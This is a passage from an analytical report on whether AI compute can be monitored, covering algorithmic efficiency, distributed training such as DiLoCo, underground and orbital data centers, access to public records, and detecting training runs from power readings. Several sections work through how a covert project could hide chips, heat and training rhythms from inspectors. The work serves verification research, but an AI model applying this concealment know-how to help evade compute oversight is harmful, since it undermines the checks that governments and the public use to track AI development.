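Estimates of algorithmic efficiency vary more. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, analyzed the published results of more than 200 language models. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, a gain of 2.83 times a year, for a total of about 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023. (Spread evenly over eleven years, a 22,000-fold gain is closer to 2.5 times a year.)

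Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, investigated where those gains came from. They trained small models with and without individual improvements and measured how much more compute the models without them needed to reach the same error. Together, the improvements they tested cut the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. Including other researchers' estimates for improvements they hadn't tested, the total was still under 100, far below 22,000.

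They then repeated the comparison at different sizes, using transformers, the design behind today's language models, and LSTMs, an older design that reads text one piece at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Projecting this trend to the training budgets of 2023 gave a factor of about 350. A better balance between model size and training data contributed another factor of 3.7, and everything else a factor of 2.6. Together, these changes cut the compute needed by a factor of 3,360, or 2.1 a year. The first two, whose benefits depend on scale, account for 88 percent of the total in logarithmic terms, which is probably where the 90 percent figure in the debate about Plan A comes from.

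At small scale, Gundlach and colleagues think the gain over the decade may have been only about 20-fold, or roughly 1.3 times a year. Small developers would then have gained less from better methods than from better chips. This offers little reassurance about small hidden clusters, because the scale in question is extremely small. Their example is 10¹⁶ FLOP, which one H100 running at 40 percent of its peak performs in 25 seconds. Their 2023 figure for training compute is 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which takes the same chip about a year. Anyone with a few racks of H100s can train at that larger scale, where the historical gains were large.

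The same arithmetic applies to the shrinking site. In 100 days, 100,000 H100s perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If efficiency tripled every year, the compute required would take more than nine years to fall to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. The scale effects that Gundlach and colleagues measured are therefore unlikely to help those monitoring compute much before 2036. Newer methods might help only at much larger scale, but the study ends in 2023, so it can't show whether they do.

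The study gives better grounds for doubting that the past rate will continue. The measured rate depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text. Ever-larger models of this type appear to gain 63 percent a year in efficiency when compared with an LSTM, but they are twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer at every size, so against that baseline the yearly gain is zero. The threefold figure comes mostly from comparisons with methods much older than today's, whereas a hidden project in 2030 would start from today's methods and benefit only from improvements on them.

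This evidence also has limits. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated a very long way from transformers with at most 29 million parameters. Their study leaves out reasoning models, though they cite an estimate that reasoning was worth a tenfold increase in training compute, with much higher running costs. For now, a rate of 2 to 3 times a year is a reasonable assumption for the next few years, but hardly one to rely on until 2040.

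A rule that exempts small clusters would have to account for algorithmic progress. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider excluding data centers that are too small for a large training run, and they list algorithmic progress among the core difficulties of verification. Suppose a treaty exempts clusters of fewer than 760 H100e. If algorithms improve 3 times a year, a cluster just under the limit could do work that takes 100,000 H100s today after about four and a half years. At 2.1 times a year it would take about six and a half years, and at 1.3 times more than eighteen. Better chips wouldn't change these times, because the limit is set in H100e, but they would make exempt clusters physically smaller.

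### An algorithm that needs almost no hardware

Some critics of Plan A expect a sudden drop rather than a steady decline. One of them, commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement of the scenario, quotes Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who believes that today's language models are the wrong kind of algorithm. Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) argues that superintelligence will come from a different, far more efficient algorithm, perhaps in 5 to 25 years.

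His main evidence is the human brain. He thinks the cortex runs a fairly uniform learning algorithm, which is simple enough for the genome to specify but still enabled humans to invent farming, computers and rockets. He thinks somebody will eventually find such an algorithm, since one already exists. He guesses that training a human-level AI with it from scratch would take about one consumer gaming chip. In his view, tens of thousands of people and organizations could then build a superintelligence, and it would be "only marginally helpful" for governments to know where the giant data centers are and what code they run.

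The brain is good evidence that general intelligence doesn't need a gigawatt. It is weaker evidence about what a gaming chip can do, because nobody knows how much computation the brain performs or how well it would translate to ordinary chips. Byrnes doesn't defend the estimate in *Foom & Doom 1* and refers readers to an earlier post, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). There he gives 75 percent odds that one high-end gaming chip could run, though not necessarily train, such an AI. He also assumes that people, or the AI itself, have already spent several years making the algorithm more efficient.

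He expects something that isn't a language model, so it doesn't really answer him to reply that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on scale. That figure describes how language models have improved, and the study behind it gives him some support. Gundlach and colleagues found that one design change, from LSTMs to transformers, produced 72 percent of the measured gain on a logarithmic scale, so progress can come in large jumps. (Ho and colleagues credited the same change with only about a fifth.) But the transformer's advantage was modest in tiny models and grew with scale. If the next big discovery behaves the same way, the owners of large clusters will benefit first and most. Researchers may even need those clusters to notice it, because a method that works very well at large scale can look unremarkable in a small test.

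The critic who quotes Byrnes wants governments to restrict publication of advanced learning algorithms, as they already do with nuclear weapons research. One commenter in the same discussion objects that this would make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI. Another points out that the American and Chinese governments would both still know the algorithm and could each run it in secret. A third would rather restrict the supply of compute heavily and let research continue, and thinks this might gain 15 to 30 years. That gain is possible if algorithms improve at roughly the rates measured so far, but restricting supply wouldn't help against an algorithm that runs on a gaming chip, because the world already has many millions of those.

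Counting chips cannot rule out such a discovery. Its probability before 2040 is a matter of judgment, and informed people disagree widely about it. If the probability is 30 percent, there is about a 30 percent chance that locating large data centers will stop being an effective control, whatever happens to satellites and inspections.

### Why many copies still need a lot of power

A developer trains a model once, but each copy needs hardware for as long as it runs. A project could therefore train a model at an unnoticed site and still need a large site to make much use of the model.

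In the AI Futures Project's scenario for the end of 2027, a leading company uses 6 percent of its compute to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI, each thinking 50 times as fast as a human. The leading companies have 15 to 20 million H100e each by then, so the copies need about a million H100e, which draw 500 to 660 MW at 550 watts each. This is a rough estimate for a kind of AI that doesn't exist, and it assumes specialized chips. Even in Byrnes's scenario, a million copies running on one gaming chip each would need about 450 MW, because a top gaming chip of 2023 draws up to 450 watts.

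Efficiency gains shrink this number as well. If hardware efficiency improves 1.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 2.1-fold, the work of a 600 MW site would need less than 10 MW after about three and a half years. A fixed number of copies therefore eventually becomes easy to hide, just as a fixed training run does.

Power demand stays high because people use AI more as each task takes less electricity. The electricity used per AI task has been falling by at least a factor of ten a year, according to Enlit's account of the IEA report, yet AI-focused data centers used 50 percent more electricity in 2025. If all of that electricity had gone to such tasks, the number of tasks would have grown at least fifteenfold. The UK government cites projections that running generative AI will take up as much as 62 percent of the country's AI compute demand by 2035.

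A state that wanted to overtake its rivals' economies or armies with hidden AI would face the same rising standard, because it would be competing with all the AI that others run openly. Even 1 percent of 370 GW is 3.7 GW. A group that wanted help with one weapon would need only a few copies of a model and perhaps a few kilowatts. A state could also run its hidden model on declared chips, disguised as an ordinary service. Observers would see the building and its power use but have no reason to suspect the model.

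## Dispersed, underground and orbital compute, and loss of access to records

Smaller compute is harder to find, but an owner can also take compute out of view without shrinking it, by spreading the chips over many sites, putting them underground or launching them into orbit. Chips in an ordinary building can also drop out of public view if satellite images, permits and utility records become harder to get.

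### How one model can train at many sites

Training runs are hard to spread out mainly because the chips exchange updates several times a second, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains. In data parallelism, the simplest way to split a run, each site holds a full copy of the model and works through its own share of the data. After every step, the sites must average their gradients (proposed corrections to the model's parameters, the numbers it learns in training) before any of them can continue. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model with 671 billion parameters this way over home internet connections would take 5,000 years.

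Researchers at Google DeepMind published a way around this in 2023, called DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication). Training proceeds in rounds:

1. All M sites start with the same weights, θ.
2. Each site trains on its own data for H steps without contacting the others, and ends up with slightly different weights, θₘ.
3. The sites send in the differences, and the system averages them.
4. The system uses the average to update θ, and the next round begins.

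Average change = (1/M) × Σ (θ − θₘ)

Because the sites exchange data only once every H steps, traffic falls by a factor of H. The DeepMind team used values of H up to 500 and lost little quality, but the loss grows with the number of sites. According to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight is equivalent to cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. By simple extrapolation, a run on 10,000 sites would need six times as much computation as a run on one.

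In the latest version, described in Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues' *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a central program collects updates from whichever sites have them ready, so a slow or broken site no longer holds up the rest. Douillard's *Decoupled DiLoCo* (2026) reports that Google used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States. The links carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second (Gbps), which existing connections between data centers can often supply. In simulations with eight data centers, the method needed 0.84 Gbps, compared with 198 Gbps for ordinary data parallelism.

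In real training runs, models scored 64.1 percent on average with the new method and 64.4 percent with the ordinary one. The difference may be due to chance, but scores this noisy could also hide a moderate loss of efficiency. The evidence also comes from small models. Douillard and colleagues matched ordinary training with models of up to 9 billion parameters, and their results for more than a million chips come from simulations.

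In one experiment, the researchers trained a single model on two generations of Google's chips running at different speeds, so a covert project could combine whatever chips it managed to get. In another, they trained a small model at four permanent sites while up to twelve more joined and left, to imitate chips that are free only at certain hours. Training took 62 percent as long as with the four sites alone, and the model's scores were no worse. A company with many declared data centers could use their idle hours this way for unreported training, without building anything.

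Training for reasoning is even easier to spread out. The model generates many attempts at a problem, and the developer adjusts the weights to favor the best ones. Machines anywhere can generate the attempts, even with a copy of the model that is a few updates old. In Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 run, generating the attempts took four times as much compute as updating the weights.

### The largest runs over the internet

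*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that link their own clusters from communities that pool chips over the internet. The community runs are better documented and remain small. The table estimates training compute with a standard rule of thumb, 6 × parameters × tokens, where a token is a word or part of one. It includes Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, for comparison, and Grok 4's total compute is implied by Epoch's figures.

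| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute | Compared with Grok 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² FLOP | 1/8,300 |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 1/1,700 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP | 1/1,000 |
| Grok 4 | Not published | Not published | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1 |

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of the three community runs. Anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips could join, and participants exchanged updates every 30 steps. They compressed each update by sending only the 64 largest of every 4,096 numbers, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. This took 896 bits instead of 131,072, or about 1/146 as much data. Each participant kept a running record of what it had left out and added it to later updates.

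At that rate, one update to the whole model is about 2 gigabytes, roughly the size of a downloaded film, so an internet provider would have little reason to notice it. *ImportAI 449* reports around 20 participants. If each had eight chips, the run used about 400 H100e, and each participant drew about 14 kilowatts, as much as two home chargers for electric cars. Satellites would not find sites that use so little power. The resulting model was still comparable to Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023 after training it on nearly twice as much text.

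0G Labs (2026), a blockchain company, disputes the record. It says it trained a model with 107 billion parameters in July 2025 over ordinary 1 Gbps connections, using a method described in *DiLoCoX* (2025). The claim comes from a press release, and a model with more parameters doesn't necessarily take more compute to train, because compute also depends on the amount of training text. In March 2026 the company began retraining the model in public.

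Epoch AI estimates that training runs over the internet have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for the leading models. If both trends continued, the internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch thinks a lack of chips will prevent this, though bandwidth won't. At its peak, the volunteer network folding@home, which simulates proteins, could have done 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. The money invested in Bitcoin's hardware would buy enough AI chips for about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. From these comparisons, Epoch concludes that internet runs could become 50 to 5,000 times larger.

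It adds that the current growth could last three to six years, but even a 5,000-fold increase would take less than three years at 20-fold a year. By then the leading models' training compute would have grown about 100-fold and would still be more than ten times larger. Epoch's main conclusion, that training runs over the internet won't catch up this decade, therefore looks fairly safe.

A dispersed network could still reach a fixed level of capability. One the size of folding@home could already train a model with about as much compute as the original GPT-4, and better methods will make the models from such runs more capable. As Epoch points out, this limits any regulation that relies on training happening in large data centers. For now, these networks are public. They advertise for participants, and Covenant's network put its updates where every participant could download them. A covert project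 couldn't recruit strangers this way, so it would have to own or control all of its sites.

### What spreading out hides

Much remains visible when companies link their own data centers. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10 GW training run at 23 sites in the eastern United States, connected by 4,800 km of fiber. The run uses ordinary data parallelism, so the sites have to exchange gradients after every step, which would add at most 5 percent to a step of about 5 seconds. Exchanging gradients that quickly requires links of 6 million Gbps, about 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable, but the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of the buildings.

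Each of those sites would draw between 300 and 800 MW, so public analysts could find and measure them as they do now. The analysts would have more trouble establishing that all 23 were working on one model. A limit on the size of a single site would therefore miss the world's largest training run. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer big campuses while they can get the power, because a single site is simpler to run. It expects them to link several sites only for runs above about 10 GW.

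China claims to have gone further with a research network, switched on in December 2025, that joins 40 cities over about 2,000 km. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a post by a data center contractor, repeats a claim from Chinese media that the pooled computers reach 98 percent of the efficiency of a single data center. The post neither defines efficiency nor describes an independent test. The project's director says one training step for a large model takes about 16 seconds on the network, so a 2 percent loss would be about a third of a second per step. Light travels through 2,000 km of fiber and back in a fiftieth of a second, so the claim is physically possible.

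The published demonstration is less impressive than it sounds. The team sent 72 terabytes in 1.6 hours, which is 100 gigabits per second, a fast but not unusual speed for a research network. The team said the regular internet would have taken 699 days, but that assumes about 10 megabits per second, which is slower than many home connections. The 98 percent figure will remain an unproven claim until someone publishes results for a large model.

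The covert project in the Plan A scenario, with 500,000 H100e drawing 650 MW, could be divided more finely, into 650 sites of 1 MW each. No site would stand out in a satellite picture. If the extrapolation from DiLoCo holds, though, the project would need about 3.5 times as much computation, so its chips would accomplish only as much as 140,000 in one place. It would also need 650 buildings, power connections and maintenance crews. If investigators had just a 0.5 percent chance of finding each site each year, and the chances were independent, they would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one in a year. With a 0.1 percent chance per site, it would still be 48 percent. Both percentages would be lower if the sites all looked alike, because investigators could then miss all of them through the same mistake. Finding one site could lead investigators to the others, because the sites have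 to exchange data.

### Shared buildings, offices and vehicles

In a colocation building, the landlord provides space, power and cooling, and the tenants bring their own servers. A satellite picture shows the building but not which tenants are inside or what hardware they have. An Nvidia rack of 72 Blackwell chips has about 180 H100e of compute, so a little over four racks would reach the US licensing threshold of 760 H100e. Those racks could sit in a hall with hundreds of others.

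The landlord would know that something unusual was there, because racks of ordinary servers usually draw 5 to 10 kilowatts, less than a tenth as much as these racks, and seldom need liquid cooling. Landlords meter their tenants' power to bill them. A government that can demand those bills could find AI clusters in colocation buildings fairly easily, but the public can't see the bills.

An eight-chip server fits in an office's computer room, and finding one would be mostly luck. But each server provides only about 20 H100e, so hiding 500,000 H100e this way would take about 25,000 such rooms.

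Vehicles and robots could eventually hold more. If, for illustration, ten million of them each carried a computer a tenth as fast as an H100, they would have a million H100e between them. This compute would be poorly suited to training because each device has little memory and a slow wireless link, and most would be running on batteries or busy with something else. Developers can divide a model so that each device holds only part of it. According to Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), an enthusiastic opinion piece, the company Pluralis trained an 8-billion-parameter model in June 2026 on thousands of chips that included gaming cards. That is still a very small model by current standards. A fleet is better suited to inference, since each machine can run a small model by itself. Factory records would show how many of these computers exist, and the manufacturer,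 which sends them software updates, could probably tell where most of them were.

### Underground

Recent attacks give owners a reason to protect their data centers. *Orbital data centres risk military attacks as AI drives computing demand* (Doyle and Pashankar, 2026) reports that Iranian air strikes targeted data centers across the Gulf region and that Ukrainian attacks destroyed several in Russia in October 2026. The article mentions burial as an option for government server farms, not as something AI companies are planning. Some operators have already put servers underground on a smaller scale. The Lefdal Mine data center in Norway occupies an old mine and uses water from a fjord for cooling, and an internet provider in Stockholm keeps servers in a Cold War shelter. Both companies advertise these sites, so the examples don't show how well an underground data center could be hidden.

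Analysts could see the trucks and the heap of rock from digging an underground data center for 500,000 H100e in satellite pictures, but many mines and railway projects produce more rock. At 180 H100e per rack, the data center would need about 2,800 racks. If each rack takes 10 square meters, including aisles, pumps and electrical equipment, and the halls are 6 meters high, the builders would have to remove about 170,000 cubic meters of rock, roughly as much as for 2 km of two-lane road tunnel. That is about 15,000 truckloads, or 20 a day for two years. A project that moved into an existing mine would need little digging.

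Heat is much harder to hide. The 2,800 racks would give off about 360 MW, and rock conducts heat poorly. If the walls of the halls were 20 degrees warmer than the rock 10 meters behind them, granite would carry away only about 0.4 MW, roughly a thousandth of the total. The rest has to leave in air or water. Removing it with river water that warms by 10 degrees would take nearly 9 cubic meters of water a second, enough to create a warm plume in a river or bay that a thermal satellite could detect.

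The owner's best option would be to build the site beside a facility that is expected to release a lot of heat. A large nuclear power station releases about 2 GW of waste heat, and another 360 MW might pass for normal variation or measurement error. The station would also supply electricity without a new power line across open country. An outsider who compared the station's output with what the grid received might notice the difference, but in most countries only the operator and the government have both figures.

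Burial therefore affects estimates of a site's size the most. The fans, generators and substations that analysts count at an ordinary site may all be under rock, with only a tunnel entrance and some warm water detectable from outside. A government that already suspected the site could still watch it for signs of activity, but would know much less about how many chips it held.

### In orbit

So far, orbital AI compute consists of small experiments. On October 1, 2026, a SpaceX rocket launched a test satellite for Google's Project Suncatcher, which studies whether AI computing in space is practical. The satellite carries four of Google's TPU chips (Rojas, 2026, *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*). Planet, a company that sells satellite images of the Earth, built it with Google (Beals, 2026, *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit*). Its solar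 panels supply about 1 kilowatt, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Data Centres In Space?*, and Google wants to learn how radiation and extreme temperatures affect the chips.

At that size, matching the IT power of Amazon's Indiana site would take a million satellites. Google plans to launch two more in 2027 to test laser links between them. Its long-term design has groups of 81 satellites flying within a kilometer of each other, which it thinks could become feasible around 2035 if launch costs fall to about $200 per kilogram. Current prices are $1,500 to $2,900 per kilogram, according to Free Press Journal.

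Other companies' plans are much larger and less certain. Doyle and Pashankar report that Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, has applied to US regulators to operate more than 50,000 data center satellites. An application costs little compared with a launch. Elon Musk has spoken of as many as a million satellites for SpaceX, a number Doyle and Pashankar doubt is realistic. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control specialist, told them the whole idea is "completely half-baked".

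If someone does build them, total orbital compute would be easier to estimate than compute in buildings. Governments and amateurs track satellites, and a satellite that runs on sunlight can't use more power than its panels collect:

Maximum power = panel area × 1,361 watts per square meter × panel efficiency

Solar panels that are 30 percent efficient supply about 400 watts per square meter in orbit. A satellite with 100 kilowatts for its chips would need about 250 square meters of panels, the area of a tennis court, and observers with telescopes could estimate its size. A covert project of 360 MW would need almost a square kilometer of panels, which would be impossible to hide in orbit.

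Observers would know much less about what the satellites carry. A communications satellite might have AI chips on board without anyone outside the company knowing. Google's satellite was one of 130 payloads on its rocket, and SpaceX's schedule listed it by name, but another owner could choose a vaguer name. Inspectors can't visit a satellite, and laser beams between satellites are too narrow to intercept easily from the ground. The best time to check is before launch, when inspectors could read the chips' serial numbers and seal the satellite. Chip accounting would then be simpler, because nobody could resell or swap the chips after launch, and most would burn up with the satellite at the end of its life.

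Orbital data centers could also endanger the satellites that observers rely on. They would probably fly over the poles in orbits that keep them in constant sunlight, and many imaging satellites use the same type of orbit. Jonathan McDowell, an astrophysicist who tracks launches and debris, told Doyle and Pashankar that in the worst case, missile attacks on orbital data centers could leave enough debris to make those regions unusable. Philip Johnston, who runs the orbital data center company Starcloud, expects less risk in space than on the ground, because destroying a few satellites out of a very large number would achieve little. Johnston has a commercial interest in this view, and his argument addresses whether the computing service would survive, not whether nearby satellites would.

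### Who can still get the records

The public can also lose sight of compute even if the chips stay where they are, because governments license commercial satellite companies and can restrict what they sell. From 1997, US law barred American companies from selling pictures of Israel sharper than those available from foreign suppliers, which for many years meant pixels of 2 meters. The US government changed the limit to 40 cm in 2020. Epoch needs pixels of about 30 cm to measure cooling fans, so its method would have failed completely under the 2-meter limit. Governments can also end access suddenly. In March 2025, the United States temporarily cut Ukraine off from commercial satellite pictures that it had been supplying through a government program.

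Foreign companies can fill some of these gaps. Such restrictions have mostly concerned wars and close allies, not data centers. But now that armies attack data centers, a government could argue that a public map of the centers' substations and cooling equipment helps an enemy choose targets. That argument is somewhat persuasive, and it would apply equally to permits and utility filings.

Companies already keep many of these records from the public. They often have local officials sign confidentiality agreements, and they apply for permits through subsidiaries with unfamiliar names. In Louisiana, Meta arranged power for a data center through a company called Laidley LLC. The utility still had to ask state regulators in 2024 to approve three new gas plants with a capacity of about 2.3 GW. A reader of the filing could tell that someone was planning a huge site without knowing it was Meta.

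Confidentiality can hide activity too. In 2021 the city of The Dalles, Oregon, went to court to avoid telling a newspaper how much water Google's data centers used. The city settled the next year and released the records, which showed that the data centers used 355 million gallons in 2021, more than a quarter of the city's water. Evaporating all of that water would have removed an average of about 100 MW of heat. Some of it certainly went down the drain, so the true figure is lower, but annual water records still give an upper limit on the heat removed by evaporation over the year, which a handful of satellite pictures can't provide.

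The European Union has moved partly in the other direction. Since 2024 it has required data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power to report their energy use, water use and other details every year. That is enough power for only about 380 H100s, so the rule covers sites far smaller than those public analysts can find reliably. But the EU publishes only totals and keeps the figures for individual sites confidential. Operators must publish some information themselves, except for business secrets. Data centers that serve only defense or civil protection are exempt, although those are probably the ones another government would most want to know about.

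These reports also rely on the owner's word until someone checks them. A national government can compare them with electricity meters, tax records and customs data, and it can send an inspector. Public analysts don't have their own satellites and spies, as foreign governments do, so if they lose access to the records, they will lose track of compute well before governments do. If one government then accused another of hiding a data center, outside experts would have little independent evidence to judge the accusation by.

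## What visible compute reveals about training and other workloads

If an observer still has good records, has found a data center, knows roughly how many chips it holds and can tell that they are running, the observer can calculate the most computation the site could have done. It is much harder to work out what the computation was for or who ordered it.

### An upper limit on the calculation

The total calculation done at a site, C, is:

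C = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × time

Utilization here is the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into useful arithmetic. If 100,000 H100s, each with a peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, run at 40 percent utilization for 90 days (7.8 million seconds), they perform about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The 40 percent is a common assumption, so the result is an estimate. A strict upper limit would be 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, using 100 percent and the H100's peak speed for 8-bit numbers, which is twice as high. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) estimate what a US government project could train by keeping the 40 percent but doubling the speed for 8-bit numbers.

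Actual utilization can also be much lower. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume 15 to 35 percent for the main training of Chinese models on a version of the H100 with slower links. For reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models, they assume 5 to 20 percent in the text and 1 to 10 percent in the appendix. At 5 percent, the 100,000 chips would do 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the same 90 days.

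Even a loose upper limit on compute can rule out some training runs. At their full 8-bit peak, 5,000 H100s can do about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, which is too little to train a 10²⁶ FLOP model from scratch. At that rate, they would need fifteen months to match Grok-3, which Berg and Ho put at around 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. But the limit applies only to that site. The developer could have done the rest of the training elsewhere or started from an existing model.

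### One model, thirty models or none

The 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP could have gone into one large training run, thirty runs of 10²⁵ FLOP each, or no training at all.

A model does about two FLOP per token for each active parameter, meaning each parameter it uses to process that token. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so the site could process 1.5 × 10¹⁵ tokens in the 90 days. If a billion people shared them, each would get about 17,000 tokens a day, or some 13,000 words. Inference usually gets fewer FLOP per second out of the chips than training does, so the real number of tokens would be lower, but a site this size could plausibly use all its compute to serve a very popular chatbot.

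These possibilities matter for regulation because the EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models that pose "systemic risks". The same chips, running in the same building for the same three months, could have produced no such models, one, or about thirty.

### How companies divide their compute

Knowing how AI companies usually divide their compute would help an observer choose between these possibilities. The best evidence comes from spending figures. Epoch AI estimates, from press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors, that the company spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference. Denain and Wu compared OpenAI's research spending with that of MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed theirs when they went public in January 2026. They estimated how much each company spent on the final training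 runs that produced released models.

| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share for final training runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data, models the companies never released and other research. When inference is included, final training runs took about 7 percent of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024.

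The split is uncertain even for these three companies. OpenAI's figures include a projection for the last quarter of 2024 and $1 billion for research compute that OpenAI spread over "multiple years", which Epoch took to mean two. If the period was four years, OpenAI's research spending was $7 billion. MiniMax's share depends heavily on its video models, one of which may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the video models, the share falls to 12.2 percent. For all three companies, final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending measured here, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often.

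The division also changes quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI was splitting its compute about equally between research and inference by 2025. The AI Futures Project forecast in 2025 that by late 2027 a leading company would use 35 percent of its compute for experiments, 20 percent for generating training data and 5 to 10 percent for running AI researchers. That would leave less than 40 percent for training runs and outside customers together.

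These percentages describe whole companies, so they can't simply be applied to one building. If a company does its final training at its largest site and serves users from all the others, the share for final training could be near 100 percent at that site and zero elsewhere.

Outsiders can roughly estimate a model's training compute when they know where it was trained, as with GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. Epoch thinks that Microsoft's cluster in Goodyear, Arizona, trained it, probably from May to September 2024. Using satellite images and another analyst's estimate, Epoch put the cluster at 40,000 to 100,000 H100s and the run at 90 to 165 days. At 40 percent utilization, the two low figures give 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the two high ones give 5.7 × 10²⁶. The real uncertainty is somewhat smaller, because the cluster size and run length are unlikely to be at the same extreme.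 Epoch could make this estimate only because it had evidence of which model the site was training, which satellite images couldn't have shown.

### Why GPT-5 probably took less compute than GPT-4.5

GPT-5, released in August 2025, did better than GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks, such as coding and search. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 still very likely used less training compute. OpenAI had not published the training compute of either model, so this is an outsider's judgment, but the explanation is convincing.

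Developers train a model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict huge amounts of text, and in post-training, the developer shapes how it answers and reasons. Until about September 2024, most developers used around 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New methods for training reasoning models then made post-training much more productive. Epoch roughly estimates that these methods let a developer cut pre-training compute tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a developer that spends $2 million on post-training could spend $20 million on pre-training instead of $200 million and get the same performance.

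OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks it chose not to because this would have taken more experiments, data and time, while competitors such as Anthropic were ahead in coding.

Someone watching OpenAI's data centers would probably have concluded, wrongly, that the final training run for its best model was growing. The company's spending on research compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so its visible compute was growing fast, but that final run shrank. The largest runs elsewhere weren't a good guide to the best models either. Epoch's example is Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which used more than three times as much training compute as GPT-4 but didn't clearly outperform rivals' best models.

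Some of the compute behind a model may not appear in its developer's total. A developer can use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, and Epoch thinks it isn't obvious whether the large model's training should count. The large model may also belong to another developer. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's claim that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude, Anthropic's model. If that claim is true, MiniMax's models benefited from training done on chips Anthropic was using.

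Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5. That prediction is hard to check because compute figures for models haven't improved along with maps of data centers. There seems to be no public training-compute estimate for any closed frontier model (a leading model whose developer keeps the weights private) released in 2026, though one may have been overlooked. Earlier data was also incomplete, as Epoch knew of 70 notable base models for 2023 but had training-compute values for only 44.

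### Reading the workload from the power supply

Power use offers some clues about what chips are doing. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of the strain that AI puts on power systems, describes training as a fairly steady load from hour to hour, which can last for months. The load from inference rises and falls with the number and difficulty of users' requests. If a site did only training or only inference, an observer with hourly readings could therefore make a reasonable guess about which it was.

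At a site that runs both training and inference, their power demands blend together. *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps* (2026) models a group of chips that serves users' requests first and gives training jobs whatever capacity is left. When requests drop, training fills the gap, so total power demand stays much steadier than it would with inference alone. Flat power demand at such a site is therefore not evidence that it is only training.

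More frequent power readings can reveal a training run. During a large run, thousands of chips switch together between calculating and exchanging results, so the site's power rises and falls about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that searches for this rhythm and follows it as it speeds up or slows down. The method detected at least 96 percent of training runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms in 1 percent of recordings without a main training run. It needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Ordinary utility meters usually record totals for 15 minutes or longer, which erases the rhythm.

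A 1 percent error rate would still produce about three false alarms a day, so the researchers also tested a method that combines a whole day of readings and has a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 percent. The best disguise they tried evaded this method in 13 percent of runs, but in a small experiment the disguise nearly doubled the compute needed for the same result.

The power readings were all simulated, and no one has yet tested the method on a real data center. In the standard simulation, one training run used 90 percent of the AI power. The method still found the run every time when its share was only 20 percent, which is encouraging for mixed sites. The researchers had to create their own model of how inference uses power, and they haven't checked it against real measurements. Some other work, such as processing large batches of requests offline, has a similar power rhythm. Batteries between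 the chips and the meter could also smooth out the rhythm, and an operator might install them just to protect the grid.

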